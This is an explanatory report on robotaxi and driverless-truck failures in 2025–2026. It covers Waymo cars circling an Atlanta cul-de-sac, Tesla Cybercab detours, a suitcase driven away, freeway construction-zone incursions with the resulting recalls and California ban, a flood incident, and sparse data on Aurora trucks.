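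Mahmood has a point about stalled cars, but some of the training would be necessary even if Waymo's cars never stalled. Firefighters need to know how to cut the power to a crashed electric car and how to make sure it won't drive off while they free a passenger. They also need a way to move a car in the first minutes of a shooting, because no company crew could arrive in time. In June, body-camera footage from Dallas showed a deputy constable driving away an empty Waymo car that was blocking emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). Waiting for a tow truck would have been absurd. But clearing a car stuck at a right turn on an ordinary weekday should be the operator's job.

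The available counts do not show that responders move most of the stranded cars. Even in the December power cut, Waymo's own crews and tow trucks did most of the recorded retrievals. But these counts leave out the time dispatchers spend on hold and firefighters spend waving at unresponsive cars, and Carroll's complaint is easier to support if it includes that time.

According to an article in Local News Matters, there is no easy way to capture the cost of the roadside help that San Francisco's police and firefighters have given Waymo. The city could bill the company for each call-out, but the sums might be small. Two officers who spend 15 minutes on a stalled car use half an hour of paid time. Charging for that time would cover their wages but give Waymo little reason to hire more roadside staff, and it would not make up for the officers reaching an emergency late. To change the company's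 behaviour, a city or state would probably need a penalty that rose with the length of the blockage, and it would need Waymo's stop times to calculate the penalty.

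## Trips to the wrong place: empty cars in Atlanta and passengers off course

Some failures don't block traffic. In the spring of 2026, groups of empty Waymo cars repeatedly drove into a dead-end street in Atlanta early in the morning, turned round and drove out again. The cars drove competently but had no reason to be there.

The trips in this section can go wrong in four ways. The dispatch software can send an empty car on a pointless trip, the car can follow an absurd route, it can let its passenger out in the wrong place, or the system can close the trip before the passenger has finished with the car. The next section covers cars that enter closed or flooded roads, because those cars have misread the road itself. The evidence here is thinner than for the big stalls and comes mostly from riders' posts and local television, because police and fire departments rarely had anything to record.

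### Battleview Drive

Empty Waymo cars kept circling the cul-de-sac at the end of Battleview Drive, a residential street in Buckhead, in northwest Atlanta. Passengers in the city book Waymo's cars through the Uber app. Residents told WSB-TV, the local station that first reported the episode, that they had been seeing the cars for about two months, but that the large groups had started only in the past couple of weeks. One neighbour thought 50 had come through between 6 and 7 the previous morning. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution carried the station's report on 15 May as *Empty Waymos invade Atlanta neighborhood, keep circling cul-de-sac* (2026).

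The videos make one resident's estimate of fifty cars plausible. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* describes footage of more than a dozen cars. Artvoice's *Waymo Cars Invaded An Atlanta Neighborhood And Residents Fought Back* describes another video that shows 13 in ten minutes, a rate that would give 78 in an hour. The number of different cars may have been smaller, since a car that left and came back would count twice. When WSB-TV's reporter visited around mid-morning, he saw only one car, with a person in the driver's seat.

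A neighbour told the station that the same thing was happening in "almost every little cul-de-sac in our area". None of the reports mentions an injury. Residents worried mainly about pets and about children catching the school bus, and one described two near misses, involving her cat and a dog on a leash.

One resident then put a Step2Kid sign, a child-safety marker, in the street. It kept the cars out of the cul-de-sac where they had been turning round, but they then blocked the street as more arrived behind them. A neighbour said that at one point there were "eight Waymos that were stuck trying to figure out how to turn around", and Carscoops describes them attempting three-point turns. It is unclear how long they were stuck or whether Waymo's staff had to help them out.

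Residents said they had complained to Waymo and heard nothing, so they also contacted their city council member, other representatives and the Georgia Department of Transportation. Waymo told WSB-TV that it had "already addressed this routing behavior". It told FOX 5 that it had done so with its "fleet partner", which it did not name. It did not say what had gone wrong or how many cars were affected.

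### How repositioning works, and why no alarm went off

When a robotaxi has no booking, the operator's software chooses where it should wait. Broadly, the software forecasts where the next bookings will come from, compares the forecast with where the empty cars are, and sends spare cars to areas that are short of them. Each car receives a destination, plans a route and drives there. If a booking comes in on the way, the car goes to the passenger instead. The transport industry calls this empty driving "deadheading".

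*Swarm of empty, driverless Waymos overrun Atlanta neighborhood*, from Fox News, reported Waymo's confirmation that its cars wait in areas where people often hail them. The obvious explanation is that these cars were repositioning, but they left at once instead of waiting for customers. Perhaps they found no suitable place to stop. Or they may have been bound for somewhere else, with their route planner using the cul-de-sac to turn around. In that case the fault lay in the route, as Waymo's phrase "routing behavior" suggests.

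If the route planner caused the problem, Waymo could fix it by marking the street as closed to through trips, but if the cause was the assignment, closing one street might only move the cars to the next cul-de-sac. Because of the reference to a fleet partner, it is also unclear which company's software chose the destination.

Either way, the cars had no fault that would trigger a request for help. The street was open, there was room to turn, and a car that drove to the end and left had completed its task. A human taxi driver who was sent to the same dead end for the third time that morning, and saw a dozen colleagues sent there too, would have phoned the dispatcher.

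The error is visible only across the whole fleet. Waymo knows where its cars are, so it could count how many empty ones enter each street and how many pick someone up there. Fifty empty cars entering a quiet cul-de-sac in an hour, with no pickups, would stand out against almost any normal level. An alarm based on these counts would also go off where cars are supposed to wait, so Waymo would have to exclude those places.

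A simpler safeguard is to limit how many cars can be on one small street at a time. This would also prevent crowding that has other causes. A prankster in San Francisco got 50 Waymo cars ordered to the same street, according to Fortune (2026), and each car presumably had a booking that looked genuine. Electrek (2023) reported that Cruise's robotaxis had swarmed into a congested part of Austin and caused a jam. However, a limit would sometimes turn away a car that a resident had really ordered.

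### A ten-minute trip that took seventy

Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026. Later that month, a rider with the username TyGuy539 posted on Reddit's Austin forum that his Cybercab had "held me hostage for an hour". He had booked a ride in north Austin from a supermarket, 99 Ranch Market, to the Domain, a shopping district about ten minutes away by highway. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* that the car took the rider on what he called a "massive south detour through East Austin" and that the trip lasted 70 minutes.

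Other riders in the thread suggested a likely reason. Tesla's robotaxis do not use the city's highways, and the riders said that the cars also avoid level crossings. A commuter railway, the Red Line, runs through that part of Austin, so the car would have had to follow the tracks south until it reached a bridge. The rider agreed that this matched his trip. ClubAlfa's *Tesla Cybercab* notes that he had known about the highways but had not expected such a long detour. Tesla did not comment on the cause, according to Phonandroid's *Tesla a un souci d’itinéraire avec son Cybercab*, so the riders' explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

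If they are right, nothing malfunctioned. Tesla keeps its cars off certain roads because it does not yet trust the system there, which is how an operational design domain is meant to work. But each exclusion removes links from the map, and this can leave only a few places to cross a railway. The route planner may well have found the quickest permitted route, but it had no rule for rejecting a route that was too long to be worth offering.

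Such a rule would be easy to write. The software could compare the permitted route with the one an ordinary car would take and, if the permitted route would take more than, say, twice as long, ask the customer before sending a car. According to Lambert, Tesla's app showed a price at booking but no journey time. The fare was $20, about normal for that trip, so the rider had no warning from the price either.

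The word "hostage" was a joke, since riders can end a Tesla robotaxi trip at any time, but this rider stayed in the car. Ending the trip halfway would have left him in East Austin, farther from the Domain than when he started and looking for another taxi.

Reggie Overton, who calls himself a "Tesla Ambassador", did ask for help on a similar trip. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ sold a 66-minute 2.3-mile ride* retells his post of 22 August. His destination was 2.3 miles from his pickup point, a walk of about 45 minutes, but the robotaxi's estimate was 66 minutes. He called support, which told him the estimate was a bug. The estimate dropped briefly to 16 minutes, though the route on the screen stayed the same, and then rose to 57. The support agent could see the 57-minute estimate too, but couldn't reroute the car and suggested leaving a review. Overton's group changed the destination, got out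 and called an Uber.

He got no refund at first, but Tesla announced one after his post had passed 630,000 views. It is unknown whether his car was avoiding the same kinds of road as the Cybercab. It is also unclear from the post whether the route was wrong or only the estimate, because nobody stayed in the car to find out.

### Eight circles in a car park

On 9 December 2024 Mike Johns, a technology entrepreneur from Los Angeles, was in a Waymo car on his way to Phoenix's airport when it began circling a car park. He counted eight circles, filmed the incident and posted the video on LinkedIn. News outlets reported it in early January 2025 but disagreed about where it happened. FOX Business' *Passenger in Waymo self-driving car gets stuck circling parking lot* puts him in Scottsdale, while FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo passenger almost misses flight after car drives in circles* puts him at the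 airport.

In this case, a support agent came on over the car's speakers and said that she had been notified of a possible "routing issue". The car kept circling while they talked. She told Johns that she could not control it but was "trying to pull it over", and asked him to use his app. Johns later complained to Lake (2025), in *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*, "This problem is between you and the car, not my phone". The agent dodged so many of his questions that he suspected he was talking to a machine.

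Accounts differ on how the circling ended. Johns worked out a fix himself, according to ABC13's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025). According to WebJosh's *Waymo passenger nearly misses his flight after car drives in circles*, a repost of a news story, Waymo's support staff pulled the car over remotely. A reader's comment under Leff's travel blog post *Trapped By Waymo On Way To The Airport* mentions a third report, in which the app's "edit ride" function solved the problem. The comment is weak evidence, but it would fit Johns's version, because the agent had directed him to the app. Changing the destination would have made the car plan a new route, which may have been enough to stop the circling.

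The harm was small. Waymo said the delay was five minutes, Johns said it was five to seven, and Waymo refunded the fare. The Los Angeles Times (2025) first reported that he had missed his flight, then corrected this to say he nearly missed it.

Still, for those minutes Johns could not get out of the moving car or drive it. He told ABC13 that he had wondered about climbing into the driver's seat. Even there, he could not have driven the car until a Waymo employee released the controls, as police in Austin have found.

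Pulling over after the second or third circle would have been a good fallback. It would have let Johns out without causing problems, since a car park has slow traffic and plenty of places to stop. The car presumably did not do so by itself because each circle on its own was normal driving. But repeated circling is easy to detect, since the car passes the same point in the same direction without getting any nearer to its destination. The notification to the agent suggests that some part of Waymo's system had detected a problem, but it apparently led to a phone call rather than a stop.

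Stopping does not always help when a car goes the wrong way. In Austin in 2025, another Waymo passenger, Becky Levin Navarro, was in a car that set off in the wrong direction and then parked under the MoPac Expressway, near a point where two lanes merge, while drivers behind it honked. Support told her, "We don't have a way to just physically move the cars", according to Audacy's *Passengers get “held hostage” by self-driving car in Austin*. That is consistent with remote assistance rather than remote driving. Support agents could do little to stop Johns's car or to get Levin Navarro's moving again.

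### Drop-offs in the wrong place

Well-documented drop-offs at a wrong address are rare. The fullest set of accounts comes from one man in Dallas, who posts as TexasTSLA, has owned four Teslas and films his robotaxi rides. Electrek, which is openly critical of the service, collected his posts in the article that covers Overton's trip. Tesla has not released trip records that would confirm his accounts, but he likes the company's cars and seems to have no reason to criticize its taxis unfairly.

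He wrote that on 17 August 2026 a robotaxi left him three miles from his parked car "because it was too late at night". A support agent said nothing could be done because it was the end of his shift. At 9:30 pm the same night, the app told the rider that a destination exceeded the "vehicle's remaining service time". If both posts are accurate, the service's closing time limited where people could go. Refusing a booking for that reason is fair, because the customer can make other plans, but dropping a passenger three miles short is much worse. It is also avoidable, since the software has the closing time and the trip length before the trip starts.

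Two days later he took three rides. On the second, the car missed the drop-off point and support had to "manually drive us to our destination". On the third, the car drove past the destination repeatedly until his group gave up and walked. Support may have driven the car remotely on the second ride, as the phrase suggests, or only suggested a path for it to follow; a passenger can't tell which. Either way, someone at Tesla got that car to the right place, yet three days later Overton's agent could not even change a route. Customer support and the staff who guide the cars are probably separate teams with different powers.

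Missing a drop-off can be dangerous on a fast road. A video the same rider posted in April, when the Dallas service opened, shows a robotaxi missing a highway exit and trying to pull over with traffic, in his words, "flying by 80-90mph". Continuing to the next exit would have made the trip longer but almost certainly safer. The video also suggests that Tesla's ban on highways has not applied to every trip.

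It is normal for a car to pick up or drop off a rider a short distance from the requested address, because the software looks for a nearby place where the car may stop. At Tesla's launch in Austin in June 2025, one of the invited riders, Herbert Ong, walked about a quarter of a mile to find his car. Another, Sawyer Merritt, complained that riders were "locked into whatever it chooses", Fortune (2025) reported.

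It is hard to say how far from the door a drop-off has to be before it counts as wrong, because some passengers can easily walk a quarter of a mile and others can't. A stopping place 100 metres from the address in a straight line can still be a long walk away if there is a railway in between. A check that measured the walk to the door would catch that error, but one that measured only the car's distance from the map pin would record a successful trip.

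There is no public count of how often any of this happens. Waymo's online complaint form has a category for "Pickup or Dropoff", so the company should at least know how many riders have complained.

### The suitcase in the trunk

On 27 April 2026 Di Jin, who lives in Sunnyvale, California, took his first Waymo ride, to San José Mineta International Airport. The trip went well, but when he got out and pressed the trunk release button, the trunk stayed shut and the car drove off with his suitcase. The "open trunk" command in the app didn't work either, SFist (2026) reported. He called customer service immediately, and an agent told him that the car was returning to the depot in San Francisco and could not turn round. Jin flew to San Diego without his clothes or work notes.

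The trunk failed to open, although Waymo's website says it should open automatically when a passenger gets out. That could have been a simple fault such as a bad latch, but the car also left with the luggage still inside, which is a question of design. Jacobs, in *That time when a Waymo robotaxi drove off with a passenger's luggage*, suggests that the car had left its "active ride state" before the trunk opened. Waymo has not confirmed this, but it would help explain why the car left, because once a trip is closed, the car counts as empty and the dispatch software can send it elsewhere. The customer may also lose access to the app's controls just when he needs them.

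The system could keep a trip open until the trunk has opened and shut again, or until the passenger confirms that it is empty. This would lengthen stops at the kerb. At a busy terminal, a car waiting for a reply from a passenger who has already gone to check in would be in the way of other traffic, so the wait would need a limit, perhaps a minute or two with an alert on the passenger's phone.

The agent's answer is harder to defend. The car was empty, in working order and only minutes away, and it had just driven to the terminal without trouble, so it could surely have driven back. Support lacked the authority to order this, or a tool for doing it. No fallback applied, because the driving system was carrying out the trip to the depot normally.

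Waymo found the suitcase at one of its facilities the same day. It first told Jin by email that it could not pay for a courier, and offered him two free rides to collect the case, a journey of more than two hours. It was treating the suitcase as lost property. Waymo says on its *Lost and found* page that it is not responsible for items left in a car "after your trip ends". That wording suits items a passenger forgets, but in Jin's case Waymo's own software had decided when the trip ended. The company later waived the shipping fee.

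It may not have been the first case. SFist mentions a similar complaint a year earlier from a rider in San Francisco who lost some expensive tennis gear.

### Ending a trip and correcting it

A passenger in a driverless taxi can end the trip or change it. Ending it matters more for safety, because the passenger can do so without knowing what has gone wrong. But it helps much less if the car is on a highway or miles from anywhere the passenger wants to be.

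Passengers usually change a trip by entering a new destination. Overton did this to get his car to let him out, and it may be what freed Johns. Overton and the Cybercab rider wanted to keep their destinations but reject the route, which a passenger in an ordinary taxi can do by telling the driver. None of these accounts describes a way to do this in a driverless car.

The remaining option is the support line. Waymo's *Contact Support* page tells riders who need immediate help to call through the app and, if that doesn't work, to keep their phone handy so that staff can call them. Johns, Overton and Jin all got through. Johns's agent had a warning about the route, Overton's could see the same absurd estimate he could, and Jin's knew where the car was going, but none of the agents had the means to act on that information.

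Operators have reasons to limit what agents can do. Someone impersonating a customer could have a car sent to the wrong place with the real customer inside, and an agent who picks a route from a map may send the car down a street it can't handle. These risks are small when the car is empty. An operator could therefore let any agent send an empty car back to its last drop-off point, but let only trained remote assistants change an occupied car's route. The driving system would still check the assistants' suggestions.

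The residents of Battleview Drive could not end or change the cars' trips, because the trips were not theirs. Waymo's complaint form includes a question about where the car was driving, so Waymo could group complaints about the same street and compare them with the cars' location records. Either Waymo did not do this in Atlanta, or it took longer than the residents were willing to wait.

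## Driving into closed roads and floodwater

In the spring of 2026, and again that autumn, Waymo cars drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. A car does not start its fallback if it mistakes a closed lane for an open one.

### How a car finds out that a road is closed

The closure may already be on the car's map, the car's sensors may pick up the cones and signs, or somebody may report the closure to the operator while the car is on its way.

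Maps work best for roadworks planned weeks ahead. They become inaccurate when a crew starts early, moves to the next ramp or tells nobody outside the road agency. Sensors can pick up an unannounced closure, but the driving system then has to interpret the data. Some gaps in a line of cones are wide enough for a car, so software might treat the cones as a few small objects with room in between, even though human drivers understand the line as a barrier.

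Reports of road closures depend on someone outside the car. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), Scott Moura, of the Institute of Transportation Studies at the University of California, Berkeley, described one way they reach vehicles, in which agencies working on highways feed data into exchanges that connect to the vehicles. This suits planned work, but a police officer who closes a lane after a crash is unlikely to enter the closure in a database first.

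Only one of these has to work. If they all fail, the car may still recognize the closure when it detects machinery or workers inside it, but by then it could be moving at freeway speed in a lane where people are on foot. Stopping there may put it in the workers' way, and leaving means crossing the line of cones again into moving traffic.

### Phoenix and the Bay Area, April and May 2026

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The main record of what went wrong is Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as amended on 2 July.

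The first events on its list took place in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones. Road agencies had planned the work in advance, so the closures could have been on the map, and the signs were visible to the cars' cameras. Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures.

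On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where crews were working. Waymo blamed a failure to recognise the construction zone and a driving system that had been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". It did not say how many cars each cause applied to.

The second cause is more surprising because a car could detect the cones and still drive between them. Waymo has not described the calculation, but driving software commonly compares possible paths by adding up penalties for things like coming close to another vehicle, braking hard or leaving the lane. If a lane is ending and the traffic alongside leaves no gap, the path between the cones can have the lowest total penalty. A human driver in the same position would brake and wait, or push into the next lane.

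Elliot Slade's ride that month fits this description. He and his fiancée were travelling from San Mateo to their home in San Francisco and had been on Highway 101 for about five minutes when they reached roadworks. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* quotes him as saying, "The Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge." He told ABC7 that the car first tried to move into other lanes, then went through the cones and immediately sped up. He said there were signs and lights as well as cones.

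A highway patrol car chased them, and Slade heard someone shouting at the Waymo to stop. The Waymo left the construction zone, took an exit and ended up in a residential neighbourhood. The couple took an Uber home.

This is one passenger's account, and neither outlet gave the date, though he was probably in one of the seven cars of 18 May. The acceleration frightened him most, but it makes sense if the driving system mistook the empty lane for open freeway, where cars normally speed up. The failure to stop for the police is harder to explain, because Waymo's cars are supposed to pull over when police lights flash behind them. This one apparently carried on to an exit.

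The Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. Passengers could no longer take freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, where Waymo had begun offering them only that month.

### The June recall

On 8 June Waymo's Safety Board, which had asked for more information a week earlier, decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. These were all the vehicles with the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system that could use freeways without a driver. In a statement carried by Quartz (2026), the company stressed that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and notified state and federal regulators itself.

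The new software was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably and give them more weight relative to other hazards. It would also slow the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Software can respond to much weaker evidence by slowing the car than by stopping it, because slowing for a false alarm causes only a short delay, whereas stopping for one could leave the car standing in a live lane.

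Waymo improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, which might have shortened the chase behind Slade. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures earlier and to give remote assistance more capability if a car enters one, though the filing doesn't describe the added capability.

Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and finished on 29 June. Its cars started returning to freeways on 25 June, just over five weeks after the pause began. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July, which may be when most customers noticed it.

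### October and November

Waymo extended freeway rides to Austin in September. Its cars then had eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports this count from the company's next recall filing.

The California DMV singled out two events from that period. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) attributes both dates to the DMV's spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman.

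In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes in front of traffic, with their lights on, so that nobody can pass. This opens an empty stretch of road ahead where crews can remove debris or clear a crash. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that his first traffic break after moving to California confused him, but he stayed behind the police car because an officer swerving with lights flashing plainly did not want to be overtaken. A Waymo car instead tried to pass through a gap and briefly used the shoulder. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

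That closure could not have been on any map, because it was moving along the freeway. Police also said they had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident, according to the Czech site Auto.cz's *Autonomní taxíky Waymo nesmí na kalifornské dálnice. Stahují se ze všech*. The car therefore had to detect the closure with its sensors. Auto.cz says the Waymo treated the patrol car as an obstacle to get round. That is plausible, since overtaking a slow, weaving vehicle is often reasonable, but the site gives no source.

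Also on 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three of its cars drove into freeway lanes that a crew had coned off for construction. Both details come from the November filing, as quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

The DMV's public statements describe three cars on 5 November, and the filing describes three on 9 November. These could be separate events or the same event with a wrong date. If they are separate, the DMV left out the more damaging one, because only the 9 November event came after the update.

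### The ban and the national pause

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. The order, which became public on 17 November, applied to Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department found that driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working.

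Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets on the same day. It continued testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, and it continued its service on ordinary streets, which provided more than half a million trips a week.

Before the DMV lifts the ban, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV will then review the evidence, but it has not given a timetable.

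On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, each covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. One concerned closed freeway lanes and the other officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo had already finished the update for hand signals. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy for the closed lanes and was keeping its driverless cars off freeways in the meantime.

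### Did the June remedy fail?

The DMV sees the May and November incidents as one continuing problem, which Waymo had a chance to fix but did not fix well enough. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports Groveman's statement that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the events of 18 May.

Waymo describes the problem more narrowly, attributing the closed-lane recall to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Potter quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson called the two November recalls "standard steps" in refining the technology as it expands.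 Waymo also emphasised that no collisions or injuries had occurred in the closed lanes.

Waymo can fairly argue that the traffic break was a new situation for its cars. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car's software detected a possible construction zone. There was no construction zone on 6 November, so the update could have worked as designed without affecting how the cars responded.

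The same defence doesn't work for the lanes that crews had coned off. The whole purpose of the June recall was to make the cars recognise freeway construction zones and stay out of them, but cars drove into such zones on at least one day in November. Waymo's November filing described the new defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This is close to the June wording, although lanes can also be closed for reasons other than construction. Roadworks are not unusual on American freeways, though the particular layout of cones may have been.

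The remedy was incomplete, but it may still have helped. One of its aims was to make a car slow down inside a closure. If the November cars drove at 20 mph where the May cars had sped up, the workers were in much less danger, but no public account gives the speeds. The June recall also left out the sixth generation of the driving system, which the November recall includes. Wilkins links the autumn incidents to both generations but doesn't say how many cars belonged to each.

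The raw counts don't show whether Waymo made progress between the spring and the autumn. The company listed 13 events over 38 days in the spring and 11 over 40 days in the autumn, but it also mentioned "other events" in the spring that it did not list, and its fleet had grown by the autumn. The autumn count starts on 1 October, more than three months after the cars returned to freeways. The summer may have passed without incident, or Waymo's review may only have gone back to October.

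Outsiders can't judge the June remedy because Waymo hasn't published how many closures its cars met before and after it, or how many of those were on the map. Both figures matter because the number of cars entering closed lanes can change even if their ability to recognise cones doesn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fleet passes 1,000 closed freeway lanes a week, the map lacks one in ten of them, and the sensors misread one in 100 of those that the map lacks. One car a week would then enter a closed lane (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1). If crews began a season of repairs at short notice and the map then lacked half the closures, five cars a week would enter one.

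Waymo's repairs may have fixed the cases that prompted them, but none covered closures in general. Waymo improved its handling of planned closures after Phoenix, and seven cars then drove between cones in the Bay Area. It updated the software in June, but the incidents had resumed by October. It updated the software again on 6 November, and by 9 November three cars were in a coned-off lane.

That was enough for the DMV to act, because a road worker is in the same danger whichever part of the software is at fault. NHTSA, the federal regulator, is examining another Waymo remedy in a similar way. In November it began investigating whether a late-2025 update had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update.

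### The flooded road in San Antonio

Floodwater caused a different problem, because the car detected the danger and kept driving. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car had detected water that might be too deep to cross "and proceeded at reduced speed". Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather. Nobody was hurt.

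Slowing down is the right response to a shallow puddle. A car that stopped for every sheet of water on a 40 mph road would block traffic whenever it rained, and another vehicle might hit it from behind. But the car can't easily tell a puddle from a flood, because cameras and lidar mostly detect the water's surface, not its depth. The driving system's uncertainty should have triggered a stop or a confirmation request. Instead, the car slowed down and kept going, which was safe only if the water was shallow.

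Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. It covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo defined the defect as slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads. On the day of the incident, Waymo had already restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes, so that fewer of them would encounter flooded higher-speed roads. This interim remedy narrowed the cars' operational design domain but did not change how they react to water.

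The restriction relies on somebody predicting the flood, rather than on the car judging the water. CBS News reported that Waymo suspended service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Those may have been slower streets that the recall did not address, but the interim limits had not kept the fleet out of floodwater. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that the final remedy was still under development and told Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

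In November, Waymo also chose to keep its cars off freeways. Avoiding a type of road works immediately and needs no new software, but it can leave the underlying fault in place for months.

### Police scenes and a street market

A driverless car may have fewer cues at an emergency scene than at roadworks. There may be no cones, and the barrier may be a parked police car or an officer's raised hand. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions a Waymo car that drove through the middle of a police standoff. It also mentions reports from around the same time that Waymo had made its cars drive more assertively. Such a change could make a car more likely to continue when a scene is unclear, but the article doesn't connect it to the standoff.

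Unlike the Waymo car that blocked an ambulance in Austin by stopping, a car that enters a police operation puts its passengers in danger. Officers also have to deal with it when they can least spare the attention. NHTSA complained about both kinds of failure in its July letter to developers.

The second November recall concerned a collision on 8 May. An officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Reuters, in a shorter account in The Straits Times, also reports that the officer was temporarily hidden.

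A human driver would have remembered the signal and waited. The car's software needs a rule for how long an instruction to stop remains in force once the officer is out of view. Too short a time lets the car move off into cross traffic, as it did here, but an instruction that never expires could keep the car at a junction long after the officer has left, until someone at Waymo releases it. Waymo installed its update between mid-September and 6 November, but the available accounts don't include the rule it chose.

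At about 8:40 am on Sunday 20 September, a Waymo car drove into the South Pearl Street Farmers Market in Denver while vendors were setting up their stalls, 20 minutes before the market opened. The road was not completely closed when the car arrived. The market's manager, Nicole Jarman, said that workers had moved the barricades aside to let the vendors' vehicles through and that the Waymo followed them in, according to TechSpot's *A driverless Waymo car wandered into a farmers market* (2026).

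Following other traffic is usually a good way to find a route past an obstruction, but here the other vehicles had permission to enter that the Waymo lacked, and little in their movement showed the difference. The map didn't help either. Waymo said the car was already heading for a destination on South Pearl Street when the setup began. A weekly market's hours can be added to the map, but they would have to include the setup, when the street is half open.

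Jarman said that the car was not driving recklessly, and nobody was injured. Waymo maintained that its system recognised the situation and manoeuvred out of the market. That may be true, but by then workers had been trying to stop the car and clear a path for it, and they had no way to tell it that the street was closed. The city contacted Jarman afterwards and planned to ask Waymo what market staff should do if it happened again.

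## Driverless trucks that stop on highways

There seems to be no detailed public account of a driverless truck stranded on a highway, although these trucks do most of their driving on highways, the kind of road that California closed to Waymo's cars in November 2026. The trucks may have performed well, but few have run with nobody aboard, and the companies publish almost nothing about their stops.

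### The public record

Aurora began driverless runs on Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston on 27 April 2025. Within three weeks it announced that, at the request of the truck maker Paccar, a person would ride in the front seat (Land Line, *Aurora says DOT has approved its warning device exemption*, 2025). Bot Auto, a start-up, made its first delivery with nobody aboard in the spring of 2026, a 230-mile run in Texas (OECD, *Bot Auto Completes First Fully Humanless Commercial Truck Delivery in Texas*, 2026). Kodiak hauled more than 1,300 loads for IKEA over four years with a safety observer in the truck. In October 2026 it said that trips without an observer were "only months away" (Land Line, *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027*, 2026).

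When a driverless truck stops with an observer aboard, it looks much like an ordinary breakdown. Few people see a truck stopped on a rural shoulder, while someone soon films a robotaxi stuck at a city junction.

Between 10 October 2025 and 9 January 2026, 34 Aurora trucks drove more than 500,000 miles, and their warning beacons (flashing lights on the cab) were on for nearly ten hours in total. This total is the only useful figure, and it comes from Aurora, which gave it to the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the regulator of interstate trucking. The agency published it in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for Exemption From Aurora* (2026).

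The beacons must flash throughout any stop that is not part of normal traffic, so the trucks stood on roads and shoulders for roughly ten hours in total. That could be 20 stops of half an hour or four of two and a half hours. Some of those trucks probably had people aboard who helped get them moving.

FMCSA should know more about these stops, because its *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) required companies using beacons to report how often the beacons came on, for how long, on what kind of road and why. Kodiak had also signed up, so it had to report too. But companies could mark their reports as confidential, and none seems to have become public.

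### Why a stranded truck is harder to deal with

A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes) and needs much more road to stop than a car. If it loses its forward sensors at 65 mph, it therefore travels further on outdated information than a car would. The trucks behind it need just as much road to stop.

Even a truck parked perfectly on the shoulder is very close to passing traffic, because a standard American trailer is 8.5 feet (2.6 metres) wide and a typical interstate shoulder is about 10 feet (3 metres). The 2025 waiver lets a truck with beacons be up to 122 inches (10.2 feet) wide, which is slightly wider than that shoulder.

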